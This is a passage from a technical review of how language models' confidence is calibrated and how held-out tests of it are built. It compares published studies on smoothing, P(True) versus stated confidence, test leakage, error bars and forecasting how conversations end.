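Smoothing can greatly improve calibration. After fine-tuning on one instruction dataset, Gemma 2 2B had an ECE of 0.341 on MMLU without smoothing and 0.020 with it, and its accuracy was 53% in both cases. Llama 3 8B had a lower ECE without smoothing, between 0.038 and 0.113 depending on the instruction dataset, and smoothing reduced it each time. Smoothing helped less for Llama 3 models with 1 or 3 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues attribute this to their small internal representations and large vocabularies, which make it hard for them to concentrate probability on one token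 and become overconfident.

These results seem to conflict with the finding that the supervised version of Mistral 7B stayed fairly well calibrated. Distribution shift may be one reason. The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues predicts calibration only on questions like those in the training data, while Huang and colleagues treat the exams as a different distribution from the instruction data. The measurements also differ, since Nakkiran's team used agreement among samples and Huang's team used token probabilities.

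### Confidence in a model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that the chat format makes calibration worse because a model is more confident in an answer that appears as its own. To test this, they placed an answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's message. They measured confidence with a percentage, a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high", or P(True). They repeated this for all four options of each question, so the model would not have chosen most of the answers placed in its turn.

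| Measure of confidence | Extra confidence when the answer appears as the model's own | Extra ECE |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 16 points | 0.10 |
| Percentage | 18 points | 0.18 |
| Verbal scale | 27 points | 0.26 |

These figures are averages over the six chat models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with 8, 11 and 22 points of extra confidence. Sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with users, would have had the opposite effect.

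The test does not completely isolate the effect of the answer's position, because the prompt wording also changed. For the percentage and the verbal scale, the prompts used "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other.

Scoring every option may also exaggerate the gain in calibration. Exactly one option is right, so the four confidences should add up to 100%. They added up to between 198% and 315% for answers in the assistant's turn, depending on the measure, and between 135% and 243% for answers in the user's message. Anything that lowers confidence in every option will therefore reduce ECE here, even if it does not help to separate right answers from wrong ones. But the effect also appeared on three sets of questions without listed options, where ECE was on average 0.06 to 0.18 higher for answers shown as the model's own, so putting the answer in the user's message is a simple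 change worth testing.

### Stated confidence or P(True)?

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found in *Just Ask for Calibration* that chat models' stated confidences were often better calibrated than the probabilities the models assigned to their answers. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, on open-ended questions. The table gives the ECE for GPT-3.5 Turbo on trivia (TriviaQA) and science questions (SciQ).

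| Source of confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.140 | 0.256 |
| P(True), estimated from samples | 0.164 | 0.312 |
| Stated with the answer, one guess | 0.068 | 0.234 |
| Stated with the answer, four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 |
| Stated in a second step, one guess | 0.131 | 0.340 |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the reverse, with P(True) having a lower ECE and Brier score than stated percentages for all six chat models. The average ECE was 0.29 for P(True) and 0.61 for percentages. P(True) also beat the verbal scale for every model except Gemma 3 4B.

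The choice of answers to score probably explains much of the conflict. Tian and colleagues scored only the model's best guess, while the 2026 study scored all four options, only a quarter of which are right. Suppose a model is right 73% of the time and states 90% confidence in any answer it is shown. Its ECE is 0.17 and its Brier score 0.23 if only its chosen answers are scored, but 0.65 and 0.61 if every option is scored. In the 2026 study, Qwen3 4B's stated percentages had almost exactly these higher values, with an ECE of 0.65 and a Brier score of 0.60. The ECE of its P(True) was only 0.21, so P(True) must have been lower for at least some wrong options.

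The two studies also used different prompts. In the 2023 study, stated confidence did best when the model gave its answer and confidence together, especially if it listed several guesses. The 2026 study asked about one answer at a time, in a later turn. The closest method in the 2023 study was the two-step prompt with one guess, which had a higher ECE on SciQ than either method based on probabilities.

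The studies also obtained the numbers differently. Because companies often hid token probabilities, Tian and colleagues had to estimate P(True) from samples, which is less precise than reading it directly. The 2026 study read it directly. To choose each "stated" percentage, the researchers took the model's probability for every percentage from 0 to 100, corrected it for how likely that number was without the question, and picked the percentage with the highest result. The model might have written a different number if it had answered freely.

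The choice of models may also matter. In the 2023 study, stated confidence helped Llama 2 70B, the only open model, less consistently than it helped the GPT models. On TriviaQA, Llama's stated confidence with one guess had a lower ECE than agreement (0.071 against 0.151) but a worse Brier score after temperature scaling (0.186 against 0.156), which suggests that the stated numbers were less informative.

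Neither study varied these differences one at a time. Alves and Vermeersch tested Gemma 2 2B and scored only the model's own answers. They found about the same ECE and Brier score for stated confidence and self-judging, a close relative of P(True). Their test covers only one small model, but it fits the view that P(True)'s large advantage in 2026 came mainly from scoring answers the model had not chosen. That advantage may be much smaller for a user who sees only the model's chosen answer.

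## Building in-domain and held-out tests

A held-out test is much more informative when the tester knows how it differs from the tuning data. In a new domain, the questions can be different, the model can answer a smaller share of them correctly, or the signals of a correct answer can relate to correctness differently than before. These changes affect calibration in different ways.

### What can change between domains

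A model's confidence depends on signals, such as how familiar a topic is or how strongly the model prefers one answer. Write $s$ for the signals that accompany an answer, $c(s)$ for the confidence the model then assigns, $r(s)$ for the share of answers with those signals that are right, and $w(s)$ for the share of test answers that have them. The accuracy at confidence $p$ is

$$\text{acc}(p) = \frac{\sum_{s:\,c(s)=p} w(s)\,r(s)}{\sum_{s:\,c(s)=p} w(s)},$$

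and the model is calibrated if this equals $p$ for every $p$ it uses. A new domain can change $w$, $r$ or both.

Under covariate shift, only the mix of questions changes, so $w$ changes and $r$ stays the same. A model whose confidence always equals $r(s)$ stays calibrated under any mix, because the formula then averages numbers that all equal $p$. If its accuracy falls, its average confidence falls with it. A model can become miscalibrated if it gives the same confidence to answers with different chances of being right. Suppose it gives every answer 80% confidence, but gets 95% of short questions and 50% of long questions right. If two-thirds of the questions are short, its accuracy is 80%. If only one-third are short, its accuracy is 65% and it is 15 points overconfident, even though its accuracy on each kind of question hasn't changed.

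In label shift, the share of right answers changes, but right answers still come with the same signals as other right answers, and wrong ones with the same signals as other wrong ones. Medical imaging has the clearest cases, since a disease may be more common at one clinic than another but look the same on a scan. If overall accuracy moves from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of being right by the same factor at every confidence. An answer with a calibrated confidence of $p$ in the old domain has a true probability $p'$ in the new one, where

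$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

If accuracy falls from 80% to 50%, the factor is 1/4. Answers with 90% confidence are then right 69% of the time, and those with 60% confidence are right 27% of the time. Label shift therefore breaks calibration at every confidence except 0 and 1, but leaves AUROC unchanged.

In concept shift, the relation between signals and correctness changes in some other way. Familiarity may be a good sign that a trivia answer is right, but on questions about popular misconceptions, the most familiar answer is often wrong, such as Sydney for the capital of Australia. A calibrated model becomes miscalibrated unless the changes happen to cancel out, and its AUROC can fall below 0.5.

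Testers usually can't observe the signals, so they can't sort a real shift neatly into these kinds. But a large calibration error with an unchanged AUROC suggests something close to label shift.

### Where shifts come from

A change of subject usually combines several shifts. A model tuned on school science may know less about contract law, and the signals that identify its right answers in science may not do so in law. Shifts also combine in image classification. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) sorts the shifts in eight datasets by cause, such as a new scanner, a different population or different label frequencies. Four of the datasets combined at least two causes.

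Difficulty can change within one subject, for example when researchers tune on easy science questions and test on hard ones, or use the easy, medium and hard splits of a negotiation dataset. How researchers selected the hard questions also matters. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. They kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong.

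This kind of filter can make a calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose GPT-4 has 80% confidence on each of 100 questions, and always answers the same 80 correctly and the other 20 incorrectly. It is calibrated on the 100 questions, but the filter keeps only the 20 it gets wrong. Models that share GPT-4's mistakes are affected too, so some of the overconfidence researchers measure on SimpleQA may come from how the questions were selected.

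Changing the answer format can worsen calibration even if the subject stays the same, as Kadavath and colleagues found when they replaced an option with "none of the above". To rule out this effect, Jin, Wang and colleagues tuned models on one set of factual questions, PopQA, and tested them on another, TriviaQA, with free-form answers in both (*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, 2026). In a separate experiment, they tuned models on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and tested them on multiple-choice exams, which changes both the format and the content.

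Translating a test has the advantage of changing the language while keeping the questions the same. MGSM, for example, contains the same 250 school mathematics problems in ten languages. Changes over time are harder to control, because a model that learned who held an office in 2023 may give the same answer with the same confidence after someone else takes over. Wei and colleagues avoided this by accepting only questions whose answers should not change and that people could already answer at the end of 2023.

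### Split designs

The simplest design reserves some questions from the source of the tuning data for testing. Jin and colleagues divided a collection of exam questions into 2,000 for tuning, 1,000 for fitting corrections and 2,000 for testing. This in-domain test is the baseline for held-out tests.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) established the basic protocol of tuning on one distribution and measuring calibration as the data move away from it. They distorted images in 16 ways, at five intensities each, to see how calibration changed as the shift grew. They also trained a text classifier on ten of 20 newsgroup categories and tested it on posts from the other ten. None of its labels was correct for those posts, so they could only check whether its confidence fell. Calibration got worse with increasing shift for every method they tried, and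 good in-domain calibration usually did not carry over to shifted data.

Images can be blurred by degrees to create distribution shift, but text has no natural equivalent. *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020) instead pairs datasets that pose the same task but come from different sources. The results below are for RoBERTa, an early language model fine-tuned as a classifier.

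| Task | Tuned on → tested on | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | SNLI → MNLI | 91% → 79% | 0.019 → 0.036 |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | Quora → Twitter | 91% → 87% | 0.023 → 0.096 |
| Which continuation is most plausible? | SWAG → HellaSWAG | 82% → 42% | 0.018 → 0.119 |

Accuracy fell least on the paraphrase task, but ECE rose more than four times as much there as on the sentence-inference task. The drop in accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how far a held-out domain is from the tuning data, at least for calibration.

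A larger step is to test on a different task of the same general type. *An Overview of Uncertainty Calibration for Text Classification* (Guo, Pasunuru and Bansal, 2021) reports such a test on a standard collection of language tasks, in which the average Brier score rose from 0.122 in-domain to 0.290 out-of-domain. The average doesn't show which tasks caused the increase.

In 2022, two studies adapted the protocol to models that judge their own answers. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) tuned GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction answers. The target confidence for each answer was GPT-3's accuracy on that type of problem. One held-out set, Multiply-divide, had new operations and was somewhat harder than the tuning set. The other, Multi-answer, had problems with several right answers, such as naming a prime below 208. It was much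 easier, with a median GPT-3 accuracy across tasks of 65%, compared with 21% on the tuning tasks.

The study also scored a constant forecast equal to GPT-3's average accuracy on the tuning set. GPT-3's average accuracy, worked out from the constant's published scores, was about 26% on the tuning set, 58% on Multi-answer and 18% on Multiply-divide. The skill figures below use each held-out set's own accuracy as the reference.

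| Source of confidence | Multi-answer: Brier (skill) | Multiply-divide: Brier (skill) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number, after tuning | 0.220 (10%) | 0.155 (−6%) |
| Probability of "True", after tuning | 0.337 (−38%) | 0.117 (20%) |
| Probability of the answer, no tuning | 0.374 (−53%) | 0.104 (29%) |
| Constant from the tuning set | 0.341 (−40%) | 0.153 (−5%) |

The first three sources rank in reverse order on the two held-out sets. If Lin and colleagues had used only one of these sets, their conclusion about whether to use stated numbers or token probabilities could have depended on which set they chose.

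Kadavath and colleagues held out whole tasks when they trained a 52-billion-parameter model to predict P(IK), the probability that it would answer a question correctly. They trained it on trivia alone in the first run and on four tasks in the second, and kept GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, out of both.

| Test | Trained on trivia: AUROC, Brier | Trained on four tasks: AUROC, Brier |
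|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.864, 0.151 | 0.873, 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928, 0.194 | 0.987, 0.042 |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 0.606, 0.431 | 0.853, 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687, 0.164 | 0.881, 0.109 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.624, 0.200 | 0.752, 0.121 |

After training on trivia, the model separated right from wrong answers very well on arithmetic, but its Brier score was far worse than after training on arithmetic. On LAMBADA, it gave low probabilities to nearly everything. GSM8K is the only held-out test in the right-hand column, so it is the best evidence that more varied training helps on a new task. But the model was usually wrong on GSM8K, which makes a low Brier score easier to get, and the broader training changed the model from mostly underconfident to overconfident.

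Recent studies often use more distant subjects. *CALIBER*, for example, moves from in-domain mathematics to held-out science and trivia, including SimpleQA. Lin's results show that several held-out sets at different distances from the in-domain data are more useful than one. It helps if at least one keeps the same answer format as the in-domain test.

### What "held out" means when the training data are unknown

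Researchers can keep a dataset out of their own tuning, but they can rarely keep it out of a model's pretraining data. Wikipedia, a standard part of pretraining data, was a source for about 3,500 of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. This overlap is not a flaw in the test, because a model must have been trained on a fact to answer a question about it without looking it up. But if the training data also includes the test questions with their answers, the model's accuracy and confidence may reflect memorization of the test. Private question sets can prevent this.

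The tuning data may be unknown too. Jin and colleagues started from four chat models that other developers had already tuned. They held out the exam questions from their own tuning on Alpaca, but the earlier developers may have used similar ones.

Researchers can still measure how their own tuning changed a model's calibration on held-out questions by testing the model before and after tuning. Both versions have the same earlier training, so although exposure to the questions in pretraining may affect both scores, it can't by itself explain why one version is worse calibrated. The comparison doesn't show how the model would do on questions it has never seen.

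### How held-out tests leak

Fitting a correction on the test domain is the most direct leak. The correction will score better on the answers used to fit it than on new ones, by roughly $k/n$ in log score for $k$ fitted parameters and $n$ answers. With 198 answers, the gap is about 0.005 for a single temperature. Fitting a separate correction at each of 20 confidence levels on the same answers raises it to about 0.10.

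The larger effect is that even one number fitted on the new domain carries information about it. For a chat model built on Llama 3.1 8B, Jin and colleagues found an uncorrected ECE of 0.178 on exam questions. A temperature fitted on data from outside the exams raised it to 0.251, while one fitted on separate exam questions lowered it to 0.022. A tester who fitted the temperature on exam questions and called the result out-of-domain would report that the method improved calibration, when a temperature fitted on other data made it worse.

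A zero-shot held-out test uses no graded answers from the new domain. A corrected held-out test uses some of them to fit a correction and scores the model on the rest. Both are legitimate, but only the corrected test assumes that the user can collect graded answers. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) has a suitable design for a corrected test. It randomly splits SimpleQA into equal halves with the same mix of answer types, such as dates and people, and uses one half for fitting and the other for testing.

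Choosing a model version or a prompt by its test score also leaks test information, though less obviously. *CALIBER* saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model, every 100 training steps and picks the best of five by ECE and AUROC on its mathematics test. It reports the in-domain result on the same questions, then uses the chosen checkpoint on the held-out sets without further selection. The selection therefore makes only the in-domain score look slightly too good. If chance gave each checkpoint's ECE an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the lowest ECE among five equally good checkpoints would be about 0.012 too low on average. The real effect is probably smaller, because all five checkpoints answer the same questions and so share much of the error.

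Roschewitz and colleagues chose their training settings from in-domain results, because in practice nobody has the shifted data in advance. This keeps the shifted test data from influencing the settings. But they also found that better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration in-domain, so choosing by in-domain scores can favour a method that is worse calibrated under shift. A good compromise is to make these choices on one held-out domain and report results on another.

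Examples in the prompt can also leak information about the test domain. Kadavath and colleagues drew theirs at random from the test set itself, and their results with these prompts are not zero-shot. Even if the examples don't reveal the answer to the question being scored, they show the model what the domain's questions look like and, when they include graded answers, roughly how often it answers correctly.

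Leakage from near-copies is the easiest kind to overlook. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, so a random split of the questions would put most passages on both sides. A random split can also separate translations and paraphrases of the same question. Splitting by passage or original problem keeps all related questions on the same side.

### How precise a score is

A test uses a sample of the questions that someone might ask, so its score has a sampling error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an average score over $n$ independent questions as $\text{SE} = \text{sd}/\sqrt{n}$, where sd is the standard deviation of the scores on single questions. If a model always has confidence $p$ and its accuracy is $a$, each question adds either $(1-p)^2$ or $p^2$ to the Brier sum, so

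$$\text{SE} = |1-2p|\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

Researchers often use GPQA Diamond for held-out tests, but it is small. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it as 198 four-option science questions that two experts both answered correctly and most skilled non-experts got wrong. If a model gives 80% confidence on every question and gets half of them right, its Brier score has a standard error of 0.021, or a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.04. On SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, the interval would be ±0.009. The log score is even less stable on small tests. Over 198 questions, one wrong answer at 99.9% confidence adds 0.035 to the average log score but only 0.005 to the average Brier score.

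Asking each question several times reduces the standard error less than collecting the same number of responses to different questions would. *CALIBER* collects 12 responses to each of 198 GPQA questions, or 2,376 in all. If the model's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, the standard error of accuracy is 3.6 points with one response per question and 2.2 points with 12. Treating all 2,376 responses as independent would give 1.0 point, less than half the true error.

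Related questions cause the same mistake. Miller found that allowing for shared passages raised the standard error on DROP from 0.44 points to 1.34. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites other researchers' finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. That paper resamples whole questions, each with all its paraphrases, and recomputes the result each time. This procedure also works for ECE and AUROC, which are not simple averages over questions.

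When two models answer the same questions, the tester should compare them question by question. The variance of the difference between their average scores is

$$\text{Var}(\bar S_A - \bar S_B) = \text{Var}(\bar S_A) + \text{Var}(\bar S_B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(\bar S_A, \bar S_B),$$

and the covariance is usually positive because models tend to find the same questions hard. If their scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance.

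Even so, a test with 198 questions can detect only large differences. In Miller's example, the smallest true difference in accuracy that a test would detect 80% of the time is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 with ten. These figures contain a small arithmetic error, and the example's assumptions actually give 12.9 and 6.8. Unlimited answers per question would lower the figure only to 5.7, because the choice of questions would still be a source of error.

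A model's scores on an in-domain and a held-out test generally can't be paired question by question, because the questions differ. The variances of the two average scores then add when one is subtracted from the other, so researchers can often measure the difference between two models on the same held-out questions more precisely than how much either model deteriorated. Translated test sets are an exception, because each question has a counterpart in the other language.

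A large test can still give an imprecise AUROC if right answers are rare. The models in *CALIBER* got about 5% of SimpleQA right, or roughly 216 questions. The standard error of their accuracy is only 0.3 percentage points, but AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones, so its precision depends heavily on those 216. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.67 on such a test has a standard error of about 0.02. On GPQA, with 38% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.60, the standard error is about 0.04, only twice as large even though SimpleQA has 22 times as many questions.

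Grading mistakes also matter more when right answers are rare. If a grader accepted 1% of wrong answers on a test with 5% measured accuracy, about a fifth of the answers marked right would be wrong. Wei and colleagues read 300 responses by hand and found only two disagreements with their automatic grader, but a sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of 1%.

Averages over several datasets need a stated weighting. *CALIBER* compares its method with several others, including DCPO-lite, a simplified version of an earlier method. The table gives the Brier scores of these two for the 30-billion-parameter model, along with two averages calculated from them:

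| Method | GPQA (198) | TriviaQA (1,000) | SimpleQA (4,326) | Equal weight per dataset | Equal weight per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALIBER | 0.205 | 0.170 | 0.214 | 0.196 | 0.206 |
| DCPO-lite | 0.232 | 0.177 | 0.193 | 0.201 | 0.192 |

CALIBER has the better average if each dataset counts equally, but DCPO-lite has the better average if each question counts equally, because SimpleQA then has 78% of the weight. Weighting datasets equally suits a tester who cares about unfamiliar domains in general, but it gives the noisy GPQA result as much influence as the others. The separate scores should appear next to any average.

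### Refusals and malformed answers

Models sometimes decline to answer, and dropping those questions changes the test. On SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues found that Claude 3 Haiku did not attempt 75.3% of the questions. It answered 5.1% of all questions correctly, or 20.6% of those it attempted. GPT-4o mini attempted nearly every question and answered 8.6% of the full set correctly, so it scored higher than Haiku on all questions but much lower on attempted ones.

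The Brier score is just as sensitive to how refusals are counted. If Haiku had given each attempted answer a confidence of 20.6%, it would have been calibrated on those answers, with a Brier score of 0.16. Counting each refusal as a wrong answer with zero confidence would lower the score to 0.04. This rewards refusing, since every refusal gets a perfect score. Wei and colleagues' calibration test asked for a best guess and a confidence on every question, which avoids having to decide how to count refusals if the model complies.

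Discarding malformed answers causes a similar bias. *CALIBER* discards responses that break the required format or get stuck repeating themselves. Suppose a model states 80% confidence before reasoning on each of 100 questions, gets 72 right and 18 wrong, and never finishes the other ten. On the 90 complete answers, it is perfectly calibrated and its Brier score is 0.16. If the unfinished answers count as failures, its accuracy is 72%, it is overconfident by eight points, and its Brier score is 0.21. Unfamiliar questions may produce more malformed answers, in which case dropping them would make the shift look less harmful than it is.

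Testers should therefore report the share of missing answers for each domain, and they can also calculate how much those answers could change the Brier score. If a share $m$ is missing and the rest have a Brier score of $B$, the score for the full set must lie between $(1-m)B$ and $(1-m)B + m$, because each missing answer would score between 0 and 1. In the tests by Xi and colleagues, Qwen gave a usable confidence for only 72% of its answers on NQ-open, and those answers had a Brier score of 0.416. The score for all its answers could have been from 0.30 to 0.58. The log score has no such upper limit unless the tester clips it.

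## A worked study: forecasting how conversations end

*Deal, or no deal (or who knows)?* (Sicilia, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses both proper scores in one experiment to study chat models under several degrees of distribution shift. The researchers showed a model the beginning of a conversation and asked it for the probability of a particular ending, such as a deal or a personal attack. They tuned models with the log score and evaluated them with the Brier score on datasets not used for tuning.

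Unlike in question answering, every model here forecasts the same events, so their Brier scores are directly comparable. No forecaster can be expected to score perfectly, because a conversation's ending depends partly on what has not been said yet.

### Eight datasets and three splits

For each conversation, the researchers picked a random cut-off, at least two turns from the start and one from the end, and hid everything after it.

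| Conversations | Outcome to forecast | Average turns | Held out in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia editing disputes | Personal attack | 6 | Easy split |
| Dividing up items | Deal | 5 | Easy split |
| Craigslist sales | Buyer gets the best deal | 10 | Medium split |
| Wikipedia deletion debates | Article deleted | 9 | Medium split |
| Sharing camping supplies | Both sides happy | 11 | Medium split |
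| Court hearings | Petitioner wins | 218 | Hard split |
| Appeals for a charity | Donation | 21 | Hard split |
| Reddit debates | Personal attack | 5 | Hard split |

In each split, Sicilia and colleagues tuned a model on the five or six datasets that were not held out. They graded the splits by how much the held-out datasets had in common with the tuning data, in features such as topic, length, type of outcome and number of speakers. The grading is rough. For example, they say the hard split shares no outcome with its tuning data, but that data includes the Wikipedia disputes, which have the same outcome as the held-out Reddit debates.

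Each dataset is held out in one split and used for tuning in the other two, and its test conversations and cut-offs stay the same. The published averages weight every dataset equally, so the in-domain and held-out averages cover the same conversations. If a model does worse on the held-out tests, the drop can't be due to harder conversations.

### Two kinds of forecast

The main models were versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. Llama 2 is an open chat model that Meta released in 2023. The researchers obtained forecasts from the models in two ways. For the "yes" forecast, they asked whether the outcome would occur and took the probability of "yes" as the next token, without renormalising over "yes" and "no". For the written forecast, they asked for a percentage and extracted it from the reply.

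Most prompts also said how often the outcome occurs on average, for example that this type of conversation ends in a personal attack about 50% of the time. In some tests this average came from data, but in the zero-shot tests it was a deliberately bad guess, outside the 95% confidence interval that a sample of 50 conversations would give. For an outcome that occurs half the time, such a guess is off by at least 14 percentage points.

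### Correcting a forecast

Temperature scaling normally needs a model's raw scores, which a written percentage doesn't have. Sicilia and colleagues get around this by converting any forecast $\hat P$ into log-odds, adjusting those, and converting back:

$$\hat z = \ln\frac{\hat P}{1-\hat P}, \qquad \tilde z = \frac{\hat z}{\tau} - \beta, \qquad \hat P_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\tilde z}}.$$

The scale $\tau$ pulls forecasts towards 50% when it is above 1 and makes them more extreme when it is between 0 and 1. The bias term $\beta$ moves them all down if positive and up if negative. With $\tau = 4$ and $\beta = -0.8$, for example, a "yes" probability of 2% becomes 46% and one of 10% becomes 56%. A positive $\tau$ keeps the forecasts in the same order, so the correction can't improve discrimination within a dataset.

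The researchers fitted the correction separately for each dataset on about 250 conversations with known endings. They tried fitting both parameters with the log score and fitting $\tau$ alone, and kept whichever version had the lower Brier score on those conversations. On validation data, Kadavath and colleagues' temperature method beat this procedure only 4% of the time, and Tian and colleagues' temperature method beat it 17% of the time.

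### Tuning with the log score

For "yes" forecasts, the log score works as an ordinary training loss:

$$-\big[\,y \ln P(\text{yes}) + (1-y)\ln P(\text{no})\,\big].$$

Written forecasts are harder to tune, because a program has to extract the number from sampled text, and gradients can't pass through that step. The researchers therefore used reinforcement learning, with the negative of the log score as the reward $R$. The model learns from forecasts $t$ that a separate reference forecaster supplies:

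$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \text{ref}}\left[R(t)\,\frac{\mu(t)}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(t)}\,\nabla \ln \mu(t)\right],$$

where $\mu(t)$ is the probability that the model writes $t$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}(t)$ the probability that the reference does. The ratio corrects for how often the reference gives that forecast. To keep training stable, the researchers clipped it to between 0.5 and 1.5.

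They tried three reference forecasters. One gave random percentages centred on the average outcome. Another copied the forecasts of a model already tuned to answer "yes" or "no". The most successful used the model's internal representations to sort each dataset's conversations into ten clusters. Its forecast for each conversation was the share of that conversation's cluster in which the outcome occurred.

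The formula is exact only if the reference could give any forecast the model might write. The copying and clustering references each give only one number per conversation, so the gradient estimate is biased, although the paper describes it as unbiased, and clipping biases it further. Reinforcement learning made little difference to the results. With cluster averages as targets, it scored 24.0 on zero-shot held-out tests, compared with 24.1 for ordinary supervised tuning.

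### What the scores were

These Brier scores are multiplied by 100, so always forecasting 50% gives a score of 25. The paper's skill scores imply that always forecasting a dataset's average outcome gives about 22.6, and repeating the bad guess in the prompt gives about 24.9.

The untuned 70B model's "yes" forecasts scored 66.1, far worse than any of these constants. Squaring a gap between 0 and 1 never makes it larger, so the forecasts were on average at least 66 points away from the outcome. They were about 49 points too low on average. The model may have been confident in "no", or may have put most of its probability on other opening words. Sicilia and colleagues found that renormalising over "yes" and "no" changed forecasts by only about one point, but checked only tuned models.

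Correction brought the score down to 22.9, which is still slightly worse than always forecasting the average. The correction removed a large calibration error and showed that the forecasts contained almost no usable information. The same model's written forecasts scored 25.0 without correction or an average in the prompt, and 22.0 with correction.

The table compares the main forecasters. The corrected tests use the fitted correction and an average taken from data, while the zero-shot tests use no correction and a bad guess at the average. Untuned models have no tuning domain, so their corrected score appears in both of the first two columns.

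| Forecaster | In-domain, corrected | Held-out, corrected | Held-out, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, "yes", tuned | 21.0 | 22.4 | 23.9 |
| 7B, "yes", tuned on more data | 19.6 | 21.4 | 23.3 |
| 7B, written, tuned on more data | 22.8 | 22.8 | 23.6 |
| 7B, written, untuned | 22.7 | 22.7 | 24.3 |
| 70B, written, untuned | 22.1 | 22.1 | 23.6 |
| GPT-4, written, untuned | 20.7 | 20.7 | 22.7 |
| Repeating the average in the prompt | 22.6 | 22.6 | 24.9 |
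| Always 50% | 25 | 25 | 25 |

With about four times as much tuning data, the 7B model's "yes" forecasts had the best in-domain score, ahead of GPT-4's. Sicilia and colleagues also report the 7B model's skill against the 70B model's written forecasts under the same conditions. The 7B model led by 11.4% in-domain, 3.7% on corrected held-out tests and 0.7% on zero-shot held-out tests.

The model lost most of its lead in the first of these steps. Its Brier score rose by 1.8 points on the same conversations, even though it still had a correction fitted to the new domain. The two-parameter correction may have left some calibration error, but more likely the model had become worse at predicting which conversations would end in which way. Removing the correction and the accurate average raised its score by another 1.9 points. The same change raised the untuned 70B model's score by 1.5 points, so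 little of this second increase was specific to tuning.

### Why the ranking reversed

The results reverse between the splits, which the 0.7% average does not show. The next table gives the 7B model's skill against the 70B model on the zero-shot tests.

| 7B forecaster | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes", tuned | −12.4% | 2.2% | −3.9% | −3.7% |
| "Yes", tuned on more data | 8.9% | 2.9% | −6.9% | 0.7% |
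| Written, untuned | −10.9% | −7.5% | 1.1% | −5.1% |
| Written, tuned on cluster averages | −10.7% | −5.9% | 2.1% | −4.5% |
| The same, with more data | −10.7% | −3.7% | 4.5% | −2.3% |
| Written, tuned to copy "yes" forecasts | −14.1% | −8.2% | −8.3% | −9.7% |

The "yes" forecasts tuned on more data scored almost 20 points of skill higher than the written ones on the easy split, but 11 points lower on the hard split.

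Sicilia and colleagues suggest that chat models have some ability to express uncertainty in words, and that tuning their written forecasts may preserve it. Results from the untuned 70B model offer some support. After correction with an average from data, its written forecasts had a skill of 2.3% against the constant average, while its "yes" forecasts had a skill of −2.0%. The untuned 7B model's written forecasts also beat the untuned 70B model on the hard split.

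But the last row of the table counts against this explanation. That model also wrote its forecasts as percentages and started with the same abilities, yet tuning lowered its skill on the hard split from 1.1% to −8.3%. Writing the forecast as text did not prevent this drop, and what the model learned from mattered more.

A simpler explanation is that tuning taught the "yes" forecasts a lot about particular kinds of conversation and taught the written forecasts very little. For forecasts whose average is right,

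$$\text{Brier} = \text{Var}(y) + \sigma^2 - 2\,\text{Cov}(\hat P, y),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the forecasts. If they are calibrated, the covariance equals $\sigma^2$, and they beat the constant average by $\sigma^2$. If they have no relation to the outcome, the covariance is zero and they lose to the constant by the same amount. Varied forecasts are therefore a gamble on whether the signals behind them still work.

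The tuned "yes" forecasts beat the constant average by about 3 points in-domain. If they were calibrated, a gain of that size would require a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. The same variation would worsen the score by 3 points in a domain where the signals did not predict the outcome. The tuned written forecasts did slightly worse than the constant average even in-domain, so they had little advantage to lose. Averaged over tuning methods, the standard deviation was about 11 percentage points for the 7B model's "yes" forecasts and 5 for its written ones.

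The effect of more data fits this explanation: the "yes" forecasts improved by 21 points of skill on the easy split but got 3 points worse on the hard one, as one would expect if the model was learning patterns that only similar conversations share. However, the larger sample was also less balanced between datasets, which may have contributed to these changes.

The written forecasts still scored 23.6 in the zero-shot tests, better than the 24.9 for repeating the bad guess. They could have done this without distinguishing well between conversations. The bad guess scores 2.3 points worse than the true average would, which means it is about 15 percentage points off. A forecaster who gave every conversation the same probability, halfway between the bad guess and the true average, would score about 23.2.

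Results from two other models, the 7B Zephyr and a 1B relative of Llama 2, don't settle whether the reversal is general. After tuning on written forecasts, the two models have identical figures in all nine published columns of Brier and skill scores. Either both learned to repeat the average in the prompt, which would fit their zero-shot score of 24.9, or one row is a copying error.

### How much weight the differences can bear

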